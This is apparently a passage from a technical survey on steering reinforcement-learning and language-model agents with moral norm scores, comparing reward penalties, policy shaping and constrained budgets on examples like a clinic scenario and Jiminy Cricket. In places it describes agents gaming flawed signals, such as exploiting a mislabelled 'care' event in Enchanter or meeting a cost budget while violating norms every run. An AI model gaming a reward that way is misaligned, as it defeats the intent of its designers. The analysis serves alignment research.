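2. Pick out the policy with the highest ethical value, V* and E*, and the runner-up, V′ and E′.
3. Find the weight at which the two tie. Any larger weight is enough: λ > (V′ − V*) / (E* − E′)

The numerator is the task value that the agent gives up by behaving ethically, and the denominator is the ethical value it gains.

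In the standard example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit someone, or lose time by carrying it to a bin. The most ethical policy has a task value of 0.59 and an ethical value of 0.24. The next most ethical policy never hits anyone but earns only half as much for using the bin, with values of 1.43 and 0.12. The weight must therefore exceed the difference in task value divided by the difference in ethical value, which is 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. With a weight of 7.1, an agent that finds the best policy will in theory use the bin, and a Q-learning agent learned to do so in a test. The limit of 4.89 in the clinic is calculated the same way.

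The guarantee holds only if some policy breaks no norms and also earns the maximum possible reward for praiseworthy actions. It covers only the best policy, so an agent must learn a policy close enough to that one before the guarantee applies. The first step of the calculation also requires a model of the whole environment, which is realistic for a small grid but not for a text game with trillions of possible commands.

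*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the method to several values at once. Its example is a self-driving car whose values are safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement stands for the car's own task. The car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the three. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that this line of work assumes a complete ranking of values, in which achievement never comes first.

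Replacing the ethical reward with a learned norm score breaks the guarantee in a more basic way. The calculation finds a weight at which the agent puts the score ahead of everything else, even where the score is wrong. Suppose a kinder phrasing lowered the score for taking the key from 0.40 to 0.04, just below the 0.05 for calling the owner. Taking the key would then have both the higher task value and the lower norm score, so no weight could make the agent call the owner.

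Even a fairly accurate score can cause trouble, because learned scores almost never tie. Under hand-written rules, every permitted action has a penalty of exactly zero, so many policies tie for most ethical and the task reward decides between them. With learned scores, if doing nothing scores 0 for the clinic agent, it is the single most ethical policy, and the calculation will return a weight above 145.8 to make sure the agent chooses it. Rounding all scores below τ down to zero would restore the ties, but also the problem with the key.

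Small errors in the score can also greatly change the required weight, because the calculation divides by the gap between two ethical values. In the rubbish example, an error that halved the gap from 0.12 to 0.06 would raise the required weight from 7 to 14.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) developed MORAL, which learns rewards for social norms from several sets of demonstrations. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, so that people can tune the agent interactively. They tested it on a simulated delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. The distribution accounts for uncertainty about how much each norm should count, but changing the weights cannot correct an error in what the agent learned from the demonstrations.

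### Moral rewards for language-model agents

Developers already train most language models on a learned score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This score mixes any norms with everything else that raters like, such as clarity and tone.

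Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead wrote the moral rewards by hand. Their agent is Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. It plays the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The prompt includes the points and the last round's moves but not the game's name, and the moves are labeled "action1" and "action2" so that the model can't simply repeat what it learned about the dilemma in training.

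The researchers compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the agent receives | Behaviour after training against tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game | Its own points | Defects |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Cooperates |
| Game + deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for breaking the norm | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids breaking the norm |

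Tit-for-tat is an opponent that copies the agent's previous move. Each training run had 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The agent also lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted moves. Tennant and colleagues could have blocked such answers, but they were concerned that restricting the model's outputs might hide undesirable behaviour.

The combined reward is the penalty formula from the start of this section, with λ = 3 and a norm score that is always 0 or 1. Defecting gains 1 point in the current round whatever the opponent does, so the penalty is three times that gain. As the formula predicts, the agent keeps pursuing points where the norm allows it, and the prompt's instruction to get the highest possible score doesn't lead it to break the norm.

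In another experiment, the agent trained on its own points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. It then played less selfishly, but by the end of training it cooperated less than agents that had the moral reward from the start.

The researchers then tested the trained agents on four other games with new names for the moves. The agent with the deontological reward still almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. The agent with the utilitarian reward had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total, since it cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where two defectors get 8 points between them and two cooperators get only 2.

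Other tests also suggest that the agents had partly learned the action labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish agent looked very moral and the moral agents looked worse. When the dilemma was rewritten to be about cleaning a shared house, with no points in the prompt, the agents' choices were closer to random but still leaned toward what they had been trained to do. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the test games resemble the training game too closely to show that a moral principle has carried over. It also objects that such training rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

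A program can tell from the game's record whether the agent defected against a cooperator, so the penalty in this study was never wrong. A learned norm model would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it missed a fraction m of the violations and wrongly flagged a fraction f of the cooperative moves, both at random. The average penalty would then be 3(1 − m − f) points higher for breaking the norm than for cooperating. That exceeds the 1 point the agent gains by breaking the norm as long as m and f add up to less than two thirds, so the penalty could still deter violations despite a lot of random error. But if the model missed the same kind of violation every time, the penalty would not deter that kind, because the agent would never be penalized for it.

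A moral formula can also be used to train an agent without any reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) defines one utility function for a selfish player and another for a moral one, calculates the best move for each in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players move in turn, and trains GPT-4o to imitate those moves. The model doesn't have to discover good behaviour by trial and error, but someone has to calculate that behaviour first, which is feasible in a small game and much harder for an agent that sends emails or makes payments. A learned score is more practical for such agents, and *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) discusses how to combine learned reward models with hand-written moral rewards.

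## Policy shaping: lowering the value of disapproved actions

Policy shaping leaves the reward unchanged and makes disapproved actions less likely when the agent chooses what to do, so the norm model can affect even the agent's first step. An agent can learn from a reward penalty only after it has taken a penalized action.

Researchers first used the method with human feedback. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, simulated a teacher who watches an agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Most earlier systems had converted such labels into rewards, so the designer had to guess how many points a "wrong" should cost. Griffith and colleagues instead treated the labels as evidence about which action is best. Suppose a label is correct with probability C, and Δ is an action's number of "right" labels minus its number of "wrong" ones. If exactly one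 action in each state is best, the probability that it is this one is proportional to

(C / (1 − C))^Δ

The agent multiplies this by the probability it would have given the action from its own experience, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the clinic, suppose a teacher who is right 80% of the time has labelled the window "wrong" twice. C / (1 − C) is 4, so the window's probability falls by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16 relative to the other two actions. Its actual probability drops from about 70% to 13%, while the key's rises to 74%. If the teacher were right only half the time, the factor would be 1 and the probabilities would stay the same.

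Under softmax sampling, multiplying an action's probability by a factor has the same effect as adding a constant to its Q-value. Dividing the window's probability by 16 is equivalent to subtracting 2.77 from its Q-value.

An earlier method, action biasing, adds a positive or negative number to an action's Q-value when the agent chooses, and this influence fades if no more feedback arrives. Griffith and colleagues tested it on very small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. In all eight tests, action biasing led to more task reward than converting the same feedback into rewards, although most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The size of the bias also mattered. In *Pac-Man*, a very large bias sped up learning when the teacher was right 80% of the time, but when the teacher was right only 55% of the time, the agent did far worse than with no feedback.

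The teacher's labels in these tests marked the best moves for winning the game, so following them never conflicted with the task. A norm model, however, often labels the highest-reward action as disapproved. Its influence also has to last, because an agent that returned to its own Q-values would start breaking the window again.

### The Jiminy Cricket rule

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted policy shaping to a norm model. Their rule lowers an action's value if its norm score exceeds the threshold:

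Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if n(s, a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

They set λ to 10 and τ to 0.39, and the agent samples its action from the softmax of Q′. The deduction makes a flagged action e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely relative to the others. In the formula from *Policy Shaping*, a single "wrong" label would have the same effect only if the teacher were right about 99.995% of the time. The RoBERTa model is nowhere near that reliable, so the rule gives each of its labels far more weight than its accuracy justifies.

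Hendrycks and colleagues say that a deduction this large effectively bans the flagged actions. But the agent can still pick a flagged action if its task value exceeds every alternative's by about 10 or more. And if the norm model flags every candidate, all of their values fall by the same amount, so the agent chooses as if it had no norm model.

### Hard and soft deductions

A hard deduction takes the full λ from every action above the threshold and nothing from the rest. A soft deduction takes λ times the norm score from every action. In the clinic example with λ = 10, they give these values:

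| First step | Norm score | Original value | Hard, τ = 0.5 | Soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 0.40 | 9 | 9 | 5.00 |
| Call the owner | 0.05 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.79 |

The agent takes the key about 85% of the time under the hard deduction, but calls the owner about 86% of the time under the soft one. The soft deduction does better here because it uses the norm model's mild disapproval of taking the key, which the hard deduction's threshold discards. This advantage depends on the threshold. At 0.39, the value used in Jiminy Cricket, taking the key would barely count as a violation, and the agent would call the owner almost every time under the hard deduction too.

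Soft deductions act even on meaningless differences between low scores. In Superhero World, for example, the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier on average scored going south worse than shooting the robbers. A soft deduction with λ = 10 would subtract 3.7 from the value of going south and only 2.9 from the value of shooting, so it would push the agent towards shooting. On these average scores, a hard deduction at τ = 0.39 would change neither value, so it would fail to discourage shooting but wouldn't encourage it.

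### Whether the deduction reaches earlier decisions

Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). An engineer who adds policy shaping has to decide whether this target should use the original values Q or the lowered values Q′.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't state which they used. They describe their method as a classifier combined with "standard Q-learning", which suggests the original values. *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (Boudier, 2023), a TU Delft bachelor's thesis that adapts the Jiminy Cricket code, hints at the opposite. To add a new kind of moral score, Boudier changed both the function that calculates Q-values for training and one that retrieves an action's moral score. This is inconclusive, because the original training function may not have used the norm model.

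The choice matters a lot. If the target uses the lowered values, an accurate estimate satisfies

Q′(s, a) = r − λ·1[n(s, a) > τ] + γ max Q′(s′, a′)

where the bracketed term is 1 for a flagged action and 0 otherwise. This is the same equation that an agent with a thresholded reward penalty would learn. In this form, policy shaping is a reward penalty that the agent doesn't have to discover by trial and error, and it affects earlier decisions in the same way.

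If the target uses the original values, the agent plans as if it can still break the window. In the earlier choice between walking to the clinic and going to an open pharmacy worth 7, the agent values the walk to the clinic at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it sets off. On arrival, a soft deduction with λ = 10 makes it likely to call the owner instead of breaking the window, so the trip is worth only 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, less than going to the pharmacy. This kind of policy shaping changes what the agent does at the clinic but not its decision to go there.

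In that example the agent only loses some reward, but it can do harm if it has no acceptable option when it arrives. Suppose the owner can't be reached and the engineer uses a hard deduction with τ = 0.3. The norm model flags both the window and the key, the deductions cancel, and the agent breaks the window about 73% of the time. An agent with a reward penalty of 10 for each flagged action would learn that the clinic is worth 0 and go to the pharmacy.

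How often this happens depends on what the agent has learned. An agent trained with policy shaping from the start will rarely try the window when it has other options, so it may never learn that the window is worth 10. But when every option is flagged, it has to try one, and then it learns that the clinic gives a high reward. The problem is also more likely if an engineer adds the norm model after training, when the agent has already learned the value of every forbidden shortcut.

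Some learning methods avoid part of the problem. An actor-critic agent learns one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates their value. The critic can base its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes. Such an agent would learn that it usually ends up calling the owner, so it would choose the pharmacy. But if the window and the key were the only options, it would still go to the clinic, because the task reward for breaking in is high and contains no penalty.

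### The comparison on Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues tested policy shaping and reward penalties with the same underlying agent, CALM, on all 25 games. The wellbeing model in the table is a RoBERTa model they trained on another part of ETHICS to estimate how pleasant a situation is. The last column is calculated from the reported averages.

| Method | Immorality | Percent Completion | Immorality compared with CALM |
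| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CALM alone | 3.13 | 3.68 | |
| Hard policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64 | −39% |
| Reward penalty of 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.68 | −31% |
| Soft policy shaping | 2.42 | 3.08 | −23% |
| Hard policy shaping, wellbeing model | 2.44 | 3.96 | −22% |
| Reward penalty of 0.5, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | −60% |
| Hard policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | −96% |

Hard policy shaping had the lowest average Immorality with both the classifier and the oracle, and it barely reduced progress. With the classifier, it beat the reward penalty in 18 of the 25 games.

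The paper's text overstates the effect shown in its tables. It reports that policy shaping reduced Immorality by 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is a reduction of 39%. The researchers probably divided the difference by the smaller number, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. They also describe a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as a 34% reduction, when it is about 26%, and the same mistake would explain the 34% figure. The text reports that Immorality fell in 23 games, but the table lists a fall in only 22, with rises in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

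The average also depends heavily on two games, which account for just over half of the total improvement. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games combined, it fell by about a quarter.

CALM earns most of its reward early in an episode, while its violations accumulate at a nearly constant rate, so stopping the agent sooner would be a simpler way to reduce immoral behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues cut episodes off at different lengths and found that policy shaping reduced Immorality by more than early stopping alone could.

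#### Strength and entry point

The comparison between policy shaping and reward penalties isn't a fair test of where a norm model should act, because the methods weren't equally strong. Policy shaping subtracted 10 from the value of a flagged action, whereas the reward penalty was only 0.5. Leaving aside any later penalties, a fully learned penalty of 0.5 lowers the action's probability relative to the alternatives by a factor of only about 1.6, while a deduction of 10 lowers it by a factor of about 22,000. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for only this penalty size, so it is unclear how much of the gap a larger penalty would have closed.

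The oracle results have the same imbalance, which may explain much of the difference between 1.26 and 0.13. The oracle also gives policy shaping information that a text classifier wouldn't have. *Patronus*, a more recent TU Delft student thesis by Sagar, says that the oracle scores each candidate action by the state it leads to. The oracle can therefore flag "I pull the lever" before the agent pulls it and the bridge collapses. Even a perfect classifier couldn't do this if it received only the command, so 0.13 is too optimistic an estimate of what better text classifiers would achieve.

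Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward penalties normally have the advantage of taking an action's consequences into account. Their classifier experiments probably didn't use this advantage, since they applied the same threshold to reward penalties and policy shaping, and had set it using the scores of commands alone. They suggest that future agents could combine the two methods, with policy shaping to block obviously wrong actions and a reward penalty to catch harm that is apparent only from the result.

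Even with the oracle, the penalty did better than policy shaping in one game, *Witness*, where Immorality was 0.77 with the penalty and 1.06 with shaping. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the violations that remain under oracle shaping to situations that CALM can't avoid. An agent with a reward penalty could learn not to enter such situations, so *Witness* may be an example of the short-sightedness described above. But it is only one game, and the difference could be chance.

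#### Why the soft version did worse

Soft shaping led to more Immorality than hard shaping in 18 games and less in five. It also reduced the agent's progress from 3.68% of the score to 3.08%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores, which is consistent with the problem of low scores on harmless actions.

Part of the difference in Immorality is probably due to the size of the deductions. With the same λ, a soft deduction for a flagged action is always smaller than a hard one, because the norm score is below 1. An action that scores 0.5 loses 5 points instead of 10. Raising λ would strengthen the soft deduction but also amplify the noise, so it might not reduce violations without reducing progress even further.

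The wellbeing model shows that the choice of norm model can matter as much as the choice of deduction. It was much worse than the usual classifier at recognising immoral commands (area under the ROC curve 59.4%, compared with 72.5%), and the agent's average Immorality was higher with it. But the agent committed fewer of the most serious violations, which accounts for the fall from 0.054 to 0.040. Such violations were rare with either model.

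### Three small worlds with mixed results

Al Nahian and colleagues compared the two approaches in Superhero World, Clerk World (the post office) and Playground World, where the agent has to get ready for a sports match and can also help or annoy its teammates. They trained four kinds of actor-critic agent, five times each in every world. One learned from the task reward alone, two multiplied the task reward by the classifier's output, as described earlier, and the fourth used policy shaping.

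Policy shaping's results varied between test worlds. In Playground World, the policy-shaping agent and one of the reward-based agents each chose normative actions about 40% of the time, and all the agents earned the maximum task reward. In Superhero World, the policy-shaping agent preferred the peaceful route but followed it less consistently than either reward-based agent. In the post office, it was the only agent that regularly helped people. Al Nahian and colleagues reported that it behaved two to six times as normatively throughout training, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score they observed.

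The phrasing of the actions may explain the inconsistency in Superhero World. The classifier labeled some descriptions of peaceful actions as disapproved, and the description changed at random from step to step. Policy shaping applies each label immediately, so the same action could be likely at one step and unlikely at the next. A reward-based agent learns from many labels for the same action, so some of the errors average out.

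The formula for policy shaping is also unusual. The agent's network gives each action a logit, a number that can be positive or negative and that softmax turns into a probability. Al Nahian and colleagues multiply it by the difference between the classifier's two outputs:

new logit = old logit × ("normative" output − "non-normative" output)

If the difference is 2 for an approved action and −2 for a disapproved one, the formula gives these results:

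| Old logit | New logit if approved | New logit if disapproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | 2 |

The first row shows the intended behavior. In the second, approval makes the action less likely and disapproval makes it more likely. Even among approved actions, stronger approval can make an action less likely. For example, a logit of −1 becomes −0.5 with a factor of 0.5 but −2 with a factor of 2.

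The sign of a logit has no meaning by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But under this formula, that shift could reverse the norm model's influence. Adding the classifier's weighted difference to the logit would solve the problem. It would also match the approach in *Policy Shaping*, since multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits.

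The policy-shaping agent still helped more often in the post office, so the formula must have worked some of the time. Its main advantage over the reward-based agents is that it can choose to help even though helping earns no task reward.

But helping may have made up a larger share of the agent's actions mainly because the norm model discouraged movement, rather than because it favored helping. On average, the classifier's "non-normative" output was higher than its "normative" output for moving in each of the four directions, and its scores for helping and stamping were similar. The agent has to move to find forms, and moving counts as a task action in the researchers' measure. Discouraging movement would therefore reduce the number of forms stamped and increase helping's share of actions, and both happened. This is only a possible explanation, because the averages cover all three worlds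 and the formula can reverse a verdict.

### Separate deductions for different moral concerns

A single norm score can't distinguish an action that hurts someone from one that betrays a friend. The two Delft students split the score using moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. A designer can then weight the five concerns differently.

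Boudier used this approach to study how large the overall weight should be. A scoring model built on a dictionary of morally annotated words rated every action as morally neutral, so a group of students labelled the game *Suspect* by hand. As the weight increased, the agent's immorality fell, levelling off near zero at a weight of about 45. Progress in the game varied, with no clear relationship to the weight.

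A weight of 45 may produce a deduction close to the 10 in Jiminy Cricket, because Boudier's set-up gave each foundation a weight of only 0.2. If the experiment kept that setting, the deduction for violating one foundation with a severity of 1 would be 0.2 × 45 = 9. The levelling off makes sense because a larger deduction makes little difference once the agent almost never chooses the flagged actions. The experiment used human labels in one game, so it doesn't show what a large weight would do with a classifier that raises false alarms.

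Sagar tested five games and used Qwen3-14B, a general language model, to assign foundations to the events that the benchmark had already labelled. The rule is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of foundation i, and the vice and virtue terms are each 0 or 1. With λ = 10 and equal weights of 0.2, an action with one vice loses only 2 points. It becomes about 7 times less likely, far from an effective ban. An action with one virtue gains 2 points.

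| Agent | Percent Completion | Vices per percentage point of completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CALM alone | 6.55 | 0.09 |
| Hard shaping with the RoBERTa classifier | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| Shaping by moral foundations, equal weights | 6.29 | 0.03 |

The moral-foundations agent looks much better than the agent with the classifier, but it had a large advantage. Like the oracle, it received labels for the state that each action would lead to, and Sagar used the same labels to measure its behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show that five foundations work better than a single score. A comparison with an oracle that used a single score would have been fairer.

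The labels contained many errors. Sagar checked a random sample of 150, fully agreed with 70.7% of them and completely disagreed with 19.3%. *Enchanter* sometimes stops the player from entering a dangerous area and prints a warning, and the language model labelled this as an act of care. This label raised the value of trying to enter dangerous areas, and at least one agent exploited this. When Sagar excluded *Enchanter*, the agents' apparent gain in virtue almost disappeared, but the reduction in vices remained.

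Sagar also tried weights from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal weights put the most emphasis on care, and the agent using them did the least harm, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.83 for the moderate agent and 0.88 for the conservative one. The moderate agent cheated least, even though its fairness weight lay between the other two.

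## Constrained optimization with norm scores as costs

In constrained optimization, the engineer sets a limit on norm-breaking, and the training algorithm looks for a λ that keeps the agent within it. With a reward penalty or a deduction from action values, the engineer instead chooses λ and then finds out how often the agent breaks norms.

The formal problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define as an ordinary decision problem with one or more added cost functions, each with its own limit. With a norm model, the cost of an action is its norm score. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the expected total of discounted task reward, and let J_C(π) be the expected total of discounted norm scores:

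J_C(π) = E[n(s₀, a₀) + γ n(s₁, a₁) + γ² n(s₂, a₂) + …]

The problem is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ β. The budget β is in units of norm score, so, unlike a fixed λ, it keeps its meaning if the task reward changes scale.

### A budget for the clinic

Suppose β = 0.2 and only the first step of each route has a norm score above zero. Calling the owner costs 0.05 and leaves 0.15 of the budget unused. Taking the key costs 0.40, which is too much if the agent does it every time, but a policy can choose at random. If the agent takes the key with probability p and otherwise calls the owner, it uses the whole budget when

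0.40p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.2

This gives p = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. The return is 0.43 × 9 + 0.57 × 7.29, or about 8.02, compared with 7.29 for always calling. The agent could also use the remaining budget to break the window one time in six, but that would return only 7.74.

Algorithms usually find such a policy through the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one formula:

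L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − β)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. When λ is fixed, the term λβ is constant, so maximizing L gives the same policy as a reward penalty of weight λ. In the clinic the right multiplier is 4.89, the value at which a fixed penalty switches the agent from the key to the call. Both are then worth 7.05 after the penalty. With a lower λ the agent exceeds the budget, and with a higher one it always calls and leaves part of the budget unused. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best task return increases with β, so raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 would add about 0.49.

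Since nobody knows this value in advance, the algorithm adjusts λ as the agent learns:

1. Start with some value of λ, often zero.
2. Train the agent for a while on the reward r − λ n(s, a).
3. Run the policy and estimate its average cost, Ĉ.
4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − β)), where η is a learning rate.
5. Go back to step 2.

The multiplier λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. It can't go below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations.

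Suppose η = 2, λ starts at 0, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ in every round. It first breaks the window, which is 0.75 over budget, so λ rises to 1.5 and then to 3. Using the key is then best, but it is still 0.20 over budget, so λ rises by 0.4 a round until it reaches 5, where the agent calls the owner. Calling is 0.15 under budget, so λ drops to 4.7 and the agent goes back to the key. From then on, it repeats a seven-round cycle, using the key in three rounds (43%) and calling the owner in four.

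The average is right, but no single round produces the 43% policy, so an engineer who stops training gets an agent that always takes the key or one that always calls. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in quite simple problems. Its example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them. No fixed weighting of the rewards makes the robot learn to do this. The paper's solution is to give the agent λ as an input and keep updating λ after training. It proves that, under standard assumptions, the agent then meets the constraints in the long run and earns close to the most reward possible. This is odd for moral norms, because the agent in the clinic would call the owner until λ fell below 4.89 and then take the key,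 as though its good behaviour had earned it the right to.

An agent that samples from a softmax doesn't need to alternate, because it already randomizes its actions. With λ fixed at about 6.45, its expected cost is 0.2, but it also breaks the window about 3% of the time.

### What the budget applies to

A budget on expected cost limits the average over many runs. The clinic agent can take the neighbour's key in 43 runs out of 100, at twice the budget each time, because the other 57 cost little enough to keep the average within budget. A limit on the average is reasonable for something like noise or delay. For theft, an engineer may want a limit that applies to every run or every step.

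| The budget of 0.2 applies to | Best policy | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost over all runs | Key 43%, call 57% | 8.02 |
| The cost of each run, except for 10% of runs | Window 10%, call 90% | 7.56 |
| The cost of every run | Always call | 7.29 |
| The score of every step | Always call | 7.29 |

If a budget allows exceptions, the cost of an excepted run no longer matters, so the agent uses those runs for the worst violations. A limit on the average cost of the worst runs would take severity into account.

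On longer plans, a per-run budget limits the sum of the step scores, while a per-step budget limits their maximum. A per-run budget of 0.2 rules out both the key borrowed under a pretence and the harmless 20-step errand, but a per-step budget of 0.2 allows both. The per-step budget is equivalent to an action mask with τ = 0.2.

An agent has to know its accumulated cost to stay within a per-run budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) includes this cost in the state and penalizes every run that exceeds the budget. An infinite penalty makes the budget hold in every run, and other penalty settings limit how often runs exceed it or how high the cost gets in the worst runs.

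### Keeping to the budget during training

The multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget, so the agent can commit many violations before the penalty is large enough to stop them. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to prevent this. Before each update, CPO estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, and calculates the multiplier from scratch. It then takes the step that gains the most reward within the budget. If no small step stays within the budget, it takes one that only reduces cost.

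CPO has a worst-case bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. In tests on simulated robots, CPO kept the cost much closer to the limit than the bound guarantees. The same tests show why a fixed penalty weight λ is hard to choose. With λ = 1, a four-legged robot earned its reward at an enormous safety cost, and with λ = 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

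*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the simpler multiplier but changes how it is updated. The ordinary rule adds up how far the cost has exceeded its limit in the past, so λ lags behind the cost and both can swing up and down throughout training. The new rule, borrowed from industrial controllers, adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is rising. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, the proportional term removed most of the swings while the robots still earned high rewards. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), ordinary Lagrangian methods kept to their cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, and neither guarantees that an individual run is safe. The simulator reports the costs in these tasks, so the results don't show how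 either method handles a norm model's mistakes.

### A moral budget in Jiminy Cricket

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, brought the Lagrangian method to text games. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and added a moral network M. This network learns in the same way as a Q-value, from the target

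c + γM(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the game labels the latest event as immoral and 0 otherwise. M therefore estimates how much immorality will follow from an action, including later steps. At each training step, the algorithm updates M and the critic, moves the actor towards actions with a high task value and a low λM, and then adjusts λ by comparing M with β. A second version also tunes the multiplier's learning rate, using a held-out part of each batch of experience.

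Li and colleagues object that policy shaping is short-sighted, since an agent may avoid a minor wrong and end up where every remaining option is worse. They compare this to a self-driving car that has to break a traffic rule to avoid an accident. Their moral network can account for the accident, but so can a fixed reward penalty, which also affects earlier decisions. An agent gets this foresight by learning about future costs, which doesn't require a budget or a changing λ. Li and colleagues compared their agent with an unconstrained SAC agent and with policy shaping, but neither comparison separates the effect of learning about future costs from the effect of the budget and changing λ.

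Each comparison covered only three of the 25 games, with three runs per method. In *Zork I*, *Suspect* and *Witness*, the constrained agent behaved less immorally than the unconstrained one. The two agents got equally far in *Suspect*, but the unconstrained agent could score higher in the other two games.

Li and colleagues also report that their method is less sensitive than policy shaping to the choice of λ. They tried values of 5 and 10 for both methods in *Zork I*, *Seastalker* and *Witness*, and the choice affected immorality more under policy shaping. However, the policy-shaping agent uses Q-learning and theirs uses SAC, so the difference may come from the learning method. SAC with λ fixed at 5 and at 10 would have been a better comparison.

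There is another reason to doubt that adjusting λ explains the result. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.0001 and training lasted at most 15,000 steps. If the expected cost stayed within 1 of the budget, the update rule could move λ by no more than 1.5. (The paper gives no value for β.) Runs that started at 5 and 10 would then have finished with different multipliers, so λ settling at the right value couldn't explain their similar behaviour.

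The costs came from the benchmark's human labels, which were also used to measure the agents' behaviour afterwards. The moral network had to learn which actions lead to labelled events, but the labels were never wrong by the benchmark's standard. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a budget achieves when a text classifier supplies the costs.

### Predicted cost and true cost

The size of this gap can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose each run contains one decision, a fraction v of the decisions are true violations, and each flagged decision costs 1. If the norm model misses a fraction m of the violations and flags a fraction f of the permitted actions, the predicted cost is

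(1 − m)v + f(1 − v)

As long as m + f is below 1, keeping this within β means that

v ≤ (β − f) / (1 − m − f)

With β = 0.2, m = 0.4 and f = 0.05, up to 27% of decisions can be violations. With f = 0.25, the right-hand side is negative, so even an agent that never violated a norm would exceed the budget, and λ would rise without limit. Long runs make this more likely because false alarms add up.

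This bound assumes that m and f stay the same whatever the agent does, but they are averages over a test set and the agent chooses its own actions. What always holds is

true violation rate = predicted rate + rate of misses − rate of false alarms

with all the rates measured on the agent's own behaviour. So a budget guarantees only that the true rate is at most β plus the rate of misses, and the agent's choices affect that rate. In the clinic with τ = 0.5, the window costs 1 while the key and the call cost nothing. The best policy within a budget of 0.2 breaks the window 20% of the time and takes the key the other 80%. Its predicted cost is exactly 0.2, and every run is a violation.

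Raw norm scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. The policy that takes the key 43% of the time has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a true violation rate of 0.43. A score of 0.40 might be accurate across all neighbours' keys if 60% of the neighbours had agreed, but this neighbour hasn't. The error doesn't average out when the agent returns to the same clinic. Errors also accumulate. If the scores are too low by an average of ε per step, the discounted true cost can exceed the budget by ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9.

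*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested a similar formula on a small model that answers questions about images. Han set two budgets of 10%, one for helping with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones, and used a general 4-billion-parameter model as the scorer. If b is the scorer's average output minus the true rate, a multiplier that settles between zero and its upper limit leaves the true rate at β − b, where β is the budget. On labelled answers to harmless requests, the scorer's average output was 18% when the true refusal rate was 2%, so b was 0.16. The refusal budget was therefore impossible to meet, because it required a true rate of −6%. Its multiplier kept climbing, which pushed the model to refuse less often even though it hardly ever refused harmless requests.

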